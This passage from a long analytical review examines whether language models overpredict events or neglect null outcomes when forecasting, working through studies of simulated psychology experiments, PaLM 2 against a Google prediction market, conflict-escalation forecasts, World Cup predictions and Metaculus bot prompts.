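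But giving few low forecasts isn't necessarily an error. Suppose ten questions have a true chance of 1% and ten have a true chance of 29%. A forecaster who can't tell them apart should give 15% to all twenty, and will be perfectly calibrated without going below 5%. A crowd that can tell them apart will give much lower probabilities to the first ten and score better. The system may have given few extreme forecasts partly because it was worse than the crowd at telling more likely events from less likely ones.

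Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't make the system's forecasts too high or too low on average. Halawi and colleagues found that events the system gave a probability near zero happened even less often than it predicted, and events it gave a probability near 100% happened even more often. This pattern indicates hedging rather than yes-bias or change bias. The hedging was fairly mild overall, since standard recalibration methods did not improve the system's scores.

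The silicon crowd, Schoenegger and colleagues' group of models, leaned towards "yes" by more than hedging can explain. Halawi's system hedged, but its results give no sign of a leaning towards "yes" or towards change. Either fault makes a list of unlikely events look more alarming than it should. If a hundred events each have a 2% chance and a model never goes below 8%, its forecasts imply at least eight events when two should be expected.

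### Simulated experiments that find effects where people showed none

The figures from experiments are more dramatic. Researchers can use a model to predict an experiment's result either by describing the design and asking what the result will be, or by having the model play the participants. In the second method, they give the model what a participant in the treatment group would read and have it answer as that person might. They do this many times for both the treatment and control groups, then compare the two sets of answers with the usual statistical tests, as if they came from people. They treat the result of this comparison as the model's prediction, without asking the model whether it expects an effect.

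In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 to simulate 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals. In the latest version, from June 2025, the simulations reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor alters the effect of another.

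When the original study had found no effect, the simulations still gave a statistically significant one in 68% to 83% of cases. They gave significant results about as often when the original study had found an effect.

A significant result from such a simulation is therefore almost no evidence of whether people will show the effect. Suppose half of a researcher's hypotheses would give an effect in a human study. In the most favourable combination of the published rates, simulations give significant results for 81% of real effects and 68% of null outcomes, so a significant simulation raises the chance that a hypothesis is right from 50% to 54%. In the least favourable combination, the rates are 73% and 83%, and a significant simulation lowers the chance to 47%. A simulation may still be useful for predicting the direction of an effect, if there is one.

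The effects were also too large. Cui and colleagues measured them with Fisher's z, a transformation of the correlation coefficient r:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The simulated values were roughly two to three times the human ones. If a treatment and an outcome have a weak correlation of 0.20 among people, Fisher's z is also about 0.20. Doubling z gives a moderate correlation of 0.38, and tripling it gives a strong one of 0.54.

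### Too little variety among simulated participants

A good objection to these figures is that simulated participants are too much alike. People who read the same scenario give widely scattered answers, while a model playing a hundred people may give nearly the same answer each time. Significance tests compare the difference between groups with the scatter within them, so a trivial difference can be significant if the scatter is small enough.

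The usual measure of effect size for two groups, d, is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. With n participants in each group, the test statistic is t = d × √(n/2), and a value above about 1.96 normally counts as significant. In the made-up example below, the treatment always raises the average answer by a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

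| Participants | Standard deviation | Number per group | d | t | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.5 | No |
| Simulated, little variety | 0.2 | 100 | 0.50 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Simulated, human variety | 1.5 | 2,000 | 0.07 | 2.1 | Yes |

The model in the second row predicts the same tiny difference that people show, but its results appear to show a medium-sized effect. The last row shows that a large number of participants alone can also make a tiny difference look important. Simulated participants cost very little, so a researcher can easily generate enough of them to make a difference of no practical interest statistically significant.

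Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, used language models to simulate 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which researchers repeated well-known experiments, usually with larger samples than the originals. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 simulated effect sizes were above 4 and the largest was 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies was larger than 2. In most of the studies, the simulated effects shrank as the temperature rose. In three cases, a significant effect became significant in the opposite direction when the temperature changed.

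Low variety in the simulated answers could account for the two-to-threefold exaggeration that Cui and colleagues found. If simulated answers have between a third and a half of the human standard deviation, effect sizes will be two to three times too large even when the model gets the difference between the groups right. Cui and colleagues raise the possibility that the simulated data are less noisy, and point to the narrower confidence intervals in those data. Researchers could measure how much of the excess comes from this by comparing the differences in the original units, such as points on the scale. Low variety can't explain a simulated difference of half a point where people show none.

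One proposed remedy is to give the model detailed information about a real person and have it answer as that person, which should restore some of the missing variety. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* examines these "digital twins", and its subtitle refers to five systematic distortions, which suggests that they don't fully solve the problem.

### Some of the human null findings may be wrong

A second reply is that some of the 156 human studies with null findings may have missed real effects. If the true effect size is 0.3 and each group has 50 people, a test will detect the effect only about one time in three. A simulation that gives an effect in such cases could be right about people in general even though it disagrees with the published result.

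The Many Labs 2 studies are a useful check because their large samples make a missed effect less likely. One of them, about whether shoppers would travel to save $20, had 7,228 participants. Of the 14 studies that Saynova and colleagues simulated, nine had held up when repeated with people and five had not. If models find effects everywhere, they should have found them in those five too.

Mostly they didn't. Saynova and colleagues report precision and recall, from which it is possible to work out how many failed studies each model wrongly supported. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B supported none, and Mistral 7B supported one of four. GPT-4o did much worse, supporting three of four, though it supported only one of three at lower temperatures. (The totals vary because the researchers left out studies for which a model gave too many unusable answers.)

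These results count against the idea that simulations always find an effect, but they don't show that the models were good at recognising null outcomes. The models also missed many real effects. GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 reproduced only two of the six that had held up, and Llama at its lowest temperature reproduced one of eight. When every simulated participant gave the same answer, the researchers couldn't calculate an effect and counted the study as a failure, which overstated how often some models found no effect. Five failed studies is also a very small sample. Still, GPT-4o is the closest of the four to the models that Cui and colleagues used, and its three out of four falls within their range of 68% to 83%.

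### High correlations don't rule out missed nulls

The largest study of this kind suggests that models can predict a great deal about experiments but still exaggerate their effects. Ashokkumar and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to leave out disappointing results. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of the survey, then compared the simulated responses across versions.

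The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, about as good as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory is an unlikely explanation. It was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though still comparable to that of pooled experts. But the predictions were systematically too large. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of research with simulated participants, finds moderate to high correlations and inflated effects in both this project and the one by Cui and colleagues.

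The two findings are compatible because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If a model predicts effects of 2, 4 and 6 points and the real ones are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is twice the real size. A researcher who has some human results can correct this by multiplying all the predictions by a constant, here one half. This brings the predicted sizes closer to the real ones on average, without changing their order or their correlation with the results.

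But rescaling does little to correct predictions when the true effect is zero. Halving a simulated effect also halves its margin of error, so an effect that was statistically significant before the correction is just as significant afterwards. If a treatment does nothing, a prediction of 3 points becomes 1.5 points, which is closer but still not zero.

A model can make many such mistakes and still reach a correlation of 0.85. Suppose real effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution. Even after the best rescaling, the predictions for treatments with no effect would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. A model with this correlation would be very helpful for choosing the most promising of ten advertisements, but it could not reliably tell a treatment with a small effect from one with none.

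### Asking for the result directly

A model's simulation of an experiment may not match its forecast of the result. It might simulate a hundred participants who all respond slightly to a treatment and yet, if asked for a forecast, predict that the experiment will probably find nothing. The simulations therefore don't show that models expect most treatments to work. The 68% to 83% describes what happens when researchers use a simulation as a forecast, and they have to ask a model for its forecast to learn what it expects.

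In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and how people perceive each other. GPT-4's combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effect sizes, similar to the 0.87 for 119 human experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07. These correlations show that GPT-4 could tell larger effects from smaller ones, but not whether it expected too many effects or too few.

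*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) came closer to testing null outcomes. A field experiment tries out a treatment in ordinary life, for example by giving some families housing vouchers and tracking their employment. The paper drew 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in economics papers. For each conclusion, GPT models chose among the true one, its reverse, and usually a statement that there was no relationship. In the voucher example, the options were that vouchers reduce employment, increase it, or have no relationship to it. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it first had to identify what the answer depended on.

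The options therefore included a null outcome, but usually as a wrong answer that the researchers had added. A model that always ruled out "no relationship" and guessed between the other two options would get about 50% right when the true conclusion had a direction, compared with 33% for guessing among all three. The design also doesn't easily accommodate experiments that found no relationship, because that conclusion has no reverse.

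The models' errors were concentrated in certain conclusions. GPT got about 71% of the conclusions right nearly every time and about 18% wrong nearly every time. If true null findings made up much of that 18%, this would be strong evidence that models neglect them. Chen and colleagues instead tried to explain the errors by the topic and tone of the conclusions, and found difficulties with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. They don't report accuracy separately for null findings, so the 78% doesn't show whether models expect too much to happen.

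Models have a more basic difficulty in the natural sciences, where they can seldom predict the result correctly. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some questions offered three or four answers to choose from, some asked for a number and others for a description. Fifteen models, up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got between 14% and 26% right without web search, and human experts got about 20%.

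Sehwag and colleagues also asked experts and models how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought it impossible and about 80% when they thought it very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time however feasible they thought it was. This matters for null outcomes because a sensible forecaster should be confident of one only when theory or earlier work gives a good reason for it. But the researchers divide their main results by field, type of question and background information, not by whether the experiment found an effect, so these results don't show whether a model that did badly expected too many effects, too few, or the wrong ones.

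Comparing how often models predict a null outcome with how often one occurs would settle the question, but the headline results of these three projects don't include that comparison. Most of the evidence that models expect too many effects comes from simulations, where a lack of variety can produce the same result.

The 469 effects in the survey archive could supply a better test. Researchers would describe each experiment to a model, including the number of participants, and ask for the probability that the effect will be statistically significant. If the model's average answer were 70% and only 50% of the effects turned out significant, it would be underpredicting null outcomes by 20 points. If the effects were independent, chance would typically shift the observed share by only about two points. The true margin would be wider because effects from the same experiment share participants,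 but a bias close to the size the simulations suggest would still be easy to detect.

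## The case that the direction varies or runs the other way

Two studies suggest that the direction of language models' forecasting errors can change with the model, the subject or the wording. If the models generally expected too much change, the direction should stay the same. In one study, a Google model appeared to lean towards "no". In the other, two models gave answers at opposite extremes when asked the same question about 22 countries.

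### PaLM 2 against Google's prediction market

The test of Google's PaLM 2 is now mainly of historical interest. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) chose this older model for *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* because its training data ended in July 2022, and they needed plenty of events that had resolved after that.

Their questions came from GleanGen, a prediction market where more than 2,000 Google employees bet play money on whether events will happen. They dropped the questions about Google, because an outside model could not be expected to answer them, and kept those about Covid-19, finance, the technology industry and miscellaneous subjects. They dated all the forecasts 1 August 2022 and compared them with the market's prices that day, so that the traders knew at least as much as the model.

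The plain prompt gave PaLM 2 the event, the exact condition, the deadline, the number of days left and a short description, then asked for a probability. With this prompt, PaLM 2 had a Brier score of 0.1221, better than the market's 0.1334. Pratt and colleagues also tried six more elaborate prompts, but none scored better than the plain one. These told the model to act as an expert forecaster, break the event into steps, look for a base rate, argue both sides, answer as a series of imagined specialists, or read news headlines first.

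Surprisingly, a single simple prompt beat a market of a thousand or more traders. Pratt and colleagues suspected that PaLM 2 had an easy advantage because it tended to give low probabilities and most of the events didn't happen, so they ran three checks.

They calculated the Brier score separately for the events that happened and those that did not, then averaged the two. This "weighted Brier score" gives both groups equal influence, however many events each contains. The market scored better on this measure, with 0.1746 against 0.1955 for the plain prompt.

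Pratt and colleagues also asked PaLM 2 for forecasts with and without a written rationale. The probabilities were consistently higher when the model had to write a rationale before answering. The researchers took this as a sign that the elaborate prompts had scored worse because they raised the probabilities, not because they made the model worse at forecasting.

Finally, they reversed every question, asking for the probability that the event would not happen. The model's answers averaged 25.3% for the original questions and 60.3% for the reversed ones, which implies a 39.7% chance that the events would happen. The two averages add up to only about 86%, rather than 100%.

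Pratt and colleagues concluded that PaLM 2 was biased towards low probabilities, and that this probably explained its success against the market.

### Were the forecasts too low?

To know whether forecasts averaging 25.3% were too low, we need to know how often the events happened. The paper doesn't report this for the scored questions, but the published scores imply it. If y is the share of events that happened, the plain prompt's overall score combines its scores on the two groups:

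0.3407y + 0.0503(1 − y) = 0.1221

This gives a y of about 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.256 for the market's scores and for several of the other prompts.

These scores can't cover the whole main set of 351 questions, because 140 of those (40%) resolved "yes", and that share doesn't fit the scores. Only 78 of the questions were open on 1 August 2022. If 20 of those 78 events happened, the share is 25.6%, which fits the scores closely. The comparisons below use 25.6%, which is a calculation from the published scores and not a finding of Pratt and colleagues.

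| Forecast | Average chance given to the event | Difference from 25.6% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 32.8% | +7 points | 0.133 |
| PaLM 2, original question | 25.3% | 0 points | 0.122 |
| PaLM 2, reversed question | 39.7% | +14 points | 0.181 |

On the original questions, PaLM 2's forecasts were about right on average, with no sign that it underpredicted events. They looked low only in comparison with the market's forecasts, which were too high. The model could still have been modestly biased in either direction, because with 78 questions, luck would typically move the observed share by up to five points.

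Low probabilities alone couldn't have produced PaLM 2's score either. The best constant forecast, 25.6% on every question, would have scored 0.191. PaLM 2 scored 0.122, so it was fairly good at telling likely events from unlikely ones. It also beat the market on a second set of questions, scoring 0.106 to the market's 0.141.

The model looks worse on the weighted Brier score partly because forecasters can improve that score by exaggerating the chance of rare outcomes. On these 78 questions, a forecaster who always gave the correct average of 25.6% would score 0.309, while one who always gave 50% would score better, at 0.25. For an event with a true chance of 10%, the forecast with the best expected weighted score is about 24%. The market's higher forecasts would therefore have helped its score, though the published figures don't show by how much.

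The explanation for the elaborate prompts holds up only in part. A prompt that raises every probability should reduce the error on events that happened and increase it on events that didn't. Breaking the event into steps had this effect, improving the score on events that happened from 0.341 to 0.238 and worsening the score on the rest from 0.050 to 0.173. Prompting with imagined specialists produced a similar pattern. But higher probabilities can't explain the results of the base-rate prompt, which scored much worse on events that happened (0.455) and almost the same on the rest (0.053).

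### Low numbers are not the same as "nothing happens"

PaLM 2 gave the null outcome too little probability on the reversed questions, where a model that favoured the status quo should have given high probabilities. Its average was about 60%, although about 74% of the events did not happen.

PaLM 2 shows roughly the reverse of yes-bias, because it gave the two named outcomes too little combined probability. The models in Braun's legal tests also moved away from the option named in the question. In Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, 14 of the 16 newer models erred in the opposite direction, with answers for the good and bad outcomes that added up to more than 100%. Paleka and colleagues' consistency check would not show this difference in direction, because it takes the absolute value of the gap.

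A pull towards low numbers could explain why all of PaLM 2's average error appeared on the reversed questions, but the model may instead have been bad at handling the word "not". A third possibility is hedging combined with a pull towards low numbers. On the original question, hedging would raise the forecast for an unlikely event by a few points and the pull would lower it again, leaving no error. On the reversed question, both would lower the forecast. Two averages from 78 questions are not enough to choose between these explanations.

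### Escalation in 22 countries

The other study, Nemkova's *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), looks at armed conflict, where overpredicting and underpredicting can both do harm. Nemkova asked two models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whether fighting would escalate in a given country over a 30-day period. Escalation meant that deaths from armed conflict would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. Both models were released in 2024 and are now well behind the best systems.

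Each prompt contained only the name of the country and the period, because Nemkova wanted to find out what the models had learned about different wars in training. The test covered 660 cases, 30 for each country, and 132 of them ended in escalation.

Nemkova grouped the countries by how many English-language news articles appeared per conflict event. Myanmar had 0.29 and Israel had 63.9. In the seven least reported countries, which include Myanmar, Somalia and Yemen, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases, but it occurred in 53. In the four most heavily reported countries, Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases, but escalation occurred in five.

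The models also erred in opposite directions on the same country. Escalation occurred in 11 of the 30 Ethiopia cases. Llama predicted it in 26 and GPT-4o in none, as calculated from the published precision and recall, so the country alone can't explain the direction of the error.

Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. Llama may have treated "escalation" as a description of a country at war. If so, its constant "yes" for Myanmar was closer to a prediction that violence would continue than that it would get worse. A general habit of answering "yes" is a less likely explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B was among the models that moved away from the named option in Braun's English tests.

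But the bare prompt did not include the recent level of deaths, which the models needed to judge whether deaths would rise 30% above it. A forecaster who knows only the country's name can do little better than estimate how often escalation happens there, so giving the same answer every month is reasonable.

### Comparison with simple rules

Nemkova compared the models with several simpler methods. A persistence rule predicted escalation if deaths in the latest two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the two weeks before. This rule extends the recent trend, unlike the no-change baseline, which keeps the level constant. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, used eleven facts about the recent fighting, such as total deaths, the number of events and whether violence was rising, but not which country it was in. Nemkova fitted it to the earlier 60% of each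 country's history and tested it on the rest.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted escalations that occurred) with recall (the share of actual escalations that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The regression had an F1 of 0.402, compared with 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o. Always predicting escalation also scores 0.333, while never predicting it scores zero despite being right 80% of the time, because F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting that nothing happens. This is a serious gap for a study of null outcomes, so the next table uses the published precision and recall to reconstruct the number of predictions and the share that were correct.

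| Method | Escalations predicted | Of these, occurred | Share of all 660 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalates (no-change baseline) | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Always escalates | 660 | 132 | 20% |
| Persistence rule | 149 | 43 | 70% |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 78 | 65% |
| Llama, country name only | 456 | 110 | 44% |
| GPT-4o, country name only | 273 | 68 | 59% |
| Llama, with event counts | 201 | 42 | 62% |
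| GPT-4o, with event counts | 154 | 24 | 64% |

Both models predicted far more escalations than the 132 that occurred. GPT-4o predicted none in several countries, but it overpredicted enough in others that its total was about twice the true number. In Myanmar, it predicted escalation in all 30 cases, and escalation occurred in three.

The regression also predicted too many escalations, because Nemkova fitted it with equal total weight on escalations and non-escalations. This weighting makes it predict the rarer outcome more often. So a method can overpredict change because of what its designer chose to optimise.

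### What recent event counts changed

In a second test, Nemkova added the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months to the prompt. F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.333 to 0.168 for GPT-4o. *Invisible Conflicts*, another version of the study, reports that adding event counts also lowered both models' scores below that of the always-escalate rule in little-reported countries.

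The counts in the table show less overall bias when the models had the extra information. Both predicted many fewer escalations, and GPT-4o's total of 154 was close to the true 132. The share of correct answers also rose for both. But the models could barely predict when escalation would come, and the extra information did not improve this. GPT-4o found 24 escalations with its 154 predictions, while picking 154 cases at random would find about 31 on average. Llama found 42 with 201 predictions, while random picks would find about 40.

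Nemkova argues that the models failed to use information that a simple regression could use. The comparison is not quite equal, since the regression had death counts from the latest period, while the models had only event totals from earlier months. Different information might have helped the models more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?*, Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 weekly death counts for the past twelve weeks and summaries of recent news. GPT-4's average error in predicting monthly deaths fell from 218 to 94 in Israel and from 176 to 97 in Iran, but rose from 326 to 363 in Somalia.

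In a later study, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave the same two models much more information: 60 days of conflict statistics, economic indicators and the outputs of two conventional forecasting models. They asked whether conflict would escalate over the next two weeks in Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine. It escalated in 65 of the 310 cases. GPT-4o's scores imply that it predicted escalation in only about six cases, and it was right in one. Llama predicted escalation in about 115 cases and was right in 25.

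The models therefore erred in opposite directions when given the same evidence. Llama predicted escalation in Myanmar every time when given only the country's name, but with the full evidence it missed all eight escalations there in each of three runs.

GPT-4o's predictions changed even more when Nemkova and Indukuri had it review its first answer before giving a final one. It went from predicting about six escalations to predicting about 104, of which 23 occurred. As with PaLM 2's rationales, more deliberation led the model to predict more often that something would happen.

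There is less evidence about newer models. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) gave models news about the US-Iran conflict as it developed. The models did not simply predict that the fighting would keep growing. GPT-5.4 predicted a "messy, indirect, negotiated ceasefire" after both sides had spent days or weeks seeking a better bargaining position. But the question had already suggested de-escalation by asking for the most probable path to it.

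### How a defender of a general change bias can reply

One argument that models generally expect too much change comes from averaging PaLM 2's forecasts across the two wordings of each question. A constant pull towards low numbers reduces the event's implied probability on the original question and raises it by the same amount on the reversed one, so averaging cancels it. The average is 32.5%, about seven points above the share of events that happened. The excess could be due to luck, or to hedging, since most of the events were unlikely. Still, the remaining error is towards predicting too many events, so the PaLM 2 study doesn't support the claim that models favour the null outcome.

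The defender can also object that the conflict studies recorded "yes" or "no" answers instead of probabilities. Suppose GPT-4o estimated a 30% chance of escalation in each of the 120 cases from heavily reported countries. It would answer "no" every time, which was the best answer available and was right in 115 cases. But only 4% of the cases ended in escalation, so it would still be overpredicting change by 26 percentage points.

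The same objection applies to Ethiopia. If Llama's probabilities were mostly around 55% and GPT-4o's around 45%, the models would give opposite answers even though their probabilities were close, and both would be above the true rate of 37%. GPT-4o correctly predicted only one of 65 escalations, but even that doesn't prove its probabilities were too low, because escalation occurred in only about a fifth of the cases. Nemkova and Indukuri collected a confidence figure with each forecast, but they recalibrated these figures against the outcomes before calculating Brier scores, which removes the bias in question.

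If an answer of "escalation" meant that Llama gave it a probability above 50%, then Llama badly overpredicted escalation in the least reported countries, where it occurred only a quarter of the time. The labels are therefore better evidence that Llama overpredicts change than that it underpredicts it.

The defender can cite *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which collected actual probabilities on a wider range of subjects. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and all three gave "yes" too much probability on average, by 12, 7 and 14 points respectively. In a smaller set sorted by subject, the models on average overestimated "yes" in all five groups, by 7 points in geopolitics and up to 25 in technology. If GPT-4o overpredicts events when it gives probabilities, its many "no" answers about conflict may hide the same tendency.

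One weakness of Spiro's results is that the models could have learned some of the answers in training, since the questions resolved between 2019 and 2025 and Spiro asked them in 2025. Spiro flags 27% of the questions as likely cases, because all three models answered them correctly and with extreme confidence. Spiro argues that this leakage improves accuracy without pushing forecasts in a particular direction, so the bias estimates are conservative.

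That is true only if models have memorized events and non-events equally well. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 30% to each of 100 questions, and 30 of the events happen. If it has memorized news of ten of those events and raises its forecasts for them to 100%, its average forecast rises to 37%. It then appears to overpredict events by seven points, although every change was correct. This leakage is plausible because news reports cover what happened far more than what did not.

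Spiro also found that the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and describes them as acting like one forecaster. This correlation does not by itself show that the models lean in the same direction. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors. If about half the events happen, a forecaster that always gives 20% leans towards "no" and one that always gives 80% leans towards "yes", yet their errors are perfectly correlated.

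Spiro used only one wording for each question, so the results can't separate change bias from yes-bias. For PaLM 2, reversing the wording moved the average forecast by 14 points, as much as the largest overall bias Spiro measured among the three models.

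## How question wording, answer format and background information change the forecast

Reversing the question or asking for a rationale changed PaLM 2's forecasts, so some of the apparent neglect of null outcomes may come from how researchers ask. When a question allows only one number or label, the answer can also hide that the forecaster thinks a null outcome is quite likely. Under the same limit, a forecaster who sees a real chance of disaster may still answer "nothing".

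### One belief, several correct answers

Suppose a forecaster thinks a border dispute has a 70% chance of killing nobody next month and a 30% chance of killing 100 people. If asked for a single number, the forecaster could give the most likely value or the median, which are both 0. The forecaster could also give the mean, which is 0.3 × 100 = 30, despite being sure that the number will not be 30. The same belief can therefore produce a null forecast or a forecast of 30 deaths.

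The best answer depends on how we score it:

| Point forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 deaths | 30 | 3,000 |
| 30 deaths | 42 | 2,100 |

The best forecast is the median if answers are scored by absolute error and the mean if they are scored by squared error. A prompt that asks how many deaths the model "expects" doesn't specify which one to give. A model that rarely answers zero may be giving means, which can be above zero even when zero is the most likely outcome. Its answers therefore don't show that it gives zero a low probability.

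Asking for a full distribution helps only if the format can represent a large chance of exactly zero. In a survey of bot makers that Metaculus summarises, one prize winner reported success after asking the model for a mean and a standard deviation instead of percentiles. That format can understate the chance of zero. In the border dispute, the forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of no deaths and a 30% chance of 100. Percentiles can express this belief, with 0 up to the 70th percentile and 100 above it. The mean is 30 and the standard deviation is about 46. A normal curve with those values lowers the probability of no deaths from 70% to 26%, even if we count everything below half a death as zero, including the impossible negative values.

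### Draws at the 2026 World Cup

If a question asks only for the most likely outcome, a forecaster may never name some of the others. Suppose that in a football match the first team has a 45% chance of winning, the second has a 28% chance, and a draw has a 27% chance. About 27 in 100 such matches should end in a draw, but a forecaster who always picks the most likely result, a win for the first team, will never predict one. A draw resembles "no change" because it lies between two opposite results and is seldom the most likely of the three, though it isn't strictly a null outcome.

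In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) collected both probabilities and picks from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. About a day before each of the 104 matches, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for the three possible results and placed an imaginary bet of up to $100.

On average, the four systems gave draws between 22.7% and 23.8%. The bookmakers' odds implied 22.9%, so there is no sign that the systems neglected draws compared with the betting market. The paper doesn't report how many of their top picks were draws. A draw needs more than a third of the probability to be the top pick, so it can't have happened often unless their forecasts varied a lot around that average. In one published forecast, for Brazil against Norway, a system gave Brazil 55%, a draw 25% and Norway 20%. The draw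 was the second most likely result, but a list of picks would show only Brazil. (Norway won 2–1.)

Claude Opus 4.8 bet on draws and underdogs more often than the other systems did, and 58% of its bets went against the bookmakers' favourite. It lost 18% of the money it staked. Its average probability for a draw was 23.4%, almost the same as the market's, even though its bets alone might suggest that it expected too many draws and its picks alone that it expected too few.

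All four systems' top picks won more often than their probabilities implied, so the systems gave draws and upsets combined slightly too much probability. That may have more to do with the tournament than with the systems, since favourites also did better than the bookmakers' odds implied.

### Conflict labels and death counts

Nemkova and colleagues had GPT-4 answer in two ways about the same months. For about 60 months between 2020 and 2024 in each of five countries, GPT-4 chose one of four labels (escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace) and estimated the number of deaths. The researchers then used fixed thresholds to turn the estimate into a label, so that 400 deaths, for example, became "stable conflict". When GPT-4 had no recent information, the two kinds of label were correct this often:

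| Country | Label GPT-4 chose | Label derived from its death estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 27% | 73% |
| Sudan | 75% | 75% |
| Somalia | 17% | 83% |
| Israel | 41% | 46% |
| Iran | 47% | 75% |

The other published scores indicate that the derived label was the same every month in each country. Its accuracy is therefore how often that one label was correct, which need not mean that GPT-4 knew much more about these conflicts than its chosen labels revealed. One of the other scores is macro recall, the share of each label's months that the forecasts identified, averaged over the labels. In Ethiopia, the derived labels had a macro recall of exactly 25%. A rule that always gives the same label would get this score, because it finds every month with that label and none of the months with the other three. Its macro precision would be a quarter of its accuracy, which also matches the published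 figure. The same pattern appears in all five countries, with three labels instead of four in Somalia.

Nemkova and colleagues don't report which label it was. In Ethiopia, Sudan and Somalia it was probably "stable conflict", since they found that stable conflict and peace were more common than escalation or de-escalation. If so, the derived label meant "no change" every time, and was usually right because the level of violence seldom changed enough to count as escalation or de-escalation. The death estimates behind the label were poor, with an average error of 447 deaths a month in Ethiopia, but a poor estimate can still give the correct label if the label covers a wide enough range.

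GPT-4's chosen labels departed from the usual state much more often. In Somalia, the most common label was correct in 49 of 59 months, but GPT-4's choices were correct in only 10, so it must have chosen a different label in at least 39 of those 49 months. The same calculation for Ethiopia gives at least 27 of 43. If the usual label was "stable conflict", GPT-4 seriously underpredicted the null outcome in both countries when it had to choose a label. In Sudan, however, its labels had the same pattern of scores as the constant rule, so it didn't do this everywhere.

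The published scores for Ethiopia with and without recent news are identical to four decimal places. This could be a copying error, so the scores need some caution.

### Asking the model to consider the status quo

If the way people ask can hide the null outcome, they can also ask in a way that draws attention to it. Metaculus does this in the template prompt for its own bots, which Wilson and Bash published in full. The prompt contains the question, its resolution criteria, a summary of recent news, the date and a note that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied". Before giving a probability, the model must write down:

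- the time left before the outcome is known
- the status quo outcome if nothing changed
- a scenario that leads to "no"
- a scenario that leads to "yes".

The reminder to give the status quo extra weight comes next. The model therefore has several reasons to take seriously the possibility that nothing happens, including being told that the event has not happened yet.

In early 2025, Metaculus ran 11 bots with this prompt in a contest with 45 entrants. The bot that used OpenAI's o1 came first and the one that used GPT-4o came 44th, so results varied widely by model even with the same prompt. Because all 11 bots had the status quo instructions, the contest can't show whether those instructions helped.

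Wilson later compared the template with prompts that software had written and selected. The score was based on the Metaculus community's forecasts. Always answering 50% would score 0, and matching the community on the 230 test questions would score 38.8. Replacing the template with the better of two software-written prompts raised GPT-4.1-nano's score from −6.4 to 11.7 and GPT-4.1's from 15.0 to 21.5, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 20.3 to 18.1.

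The status quo instructions were evidently not enough to make GPT-4.1-nano a useful forecaster, but these results don't show what the instructions contributed, because the new prompts differed from the template in many ways, including long passages that required the model to argue against itself. The new prompts' apparent advantage may also not have been real. Metaculus reports that in a live contest the optimised GPT-4.1 prompt earned 2.8 points per question, compared with 4.7 for the baseline prompt.

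None of these experiments tests the status quo instruction alone. To do that, a researcher could run the template with and without the two relevant lines, using the same model and questions. For some of the questions, "yes" should be the status quo answer. Suppose a model overestimates the chance of "yes" by ten points, and the instruction moves its forecasts ten points towards the status quo. If the true chance of change is 30%, the instruction corrects the answer to "Will it change?" from 40% to 30%. But it also moves the answer to "Will it stay the same?" from 80% to 90%, when the right answer is 70%. A researcher who asked only about changes would wrongly conclude that the instruction removes the bias completely.

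### Base rates, frequencies and warnings about bias

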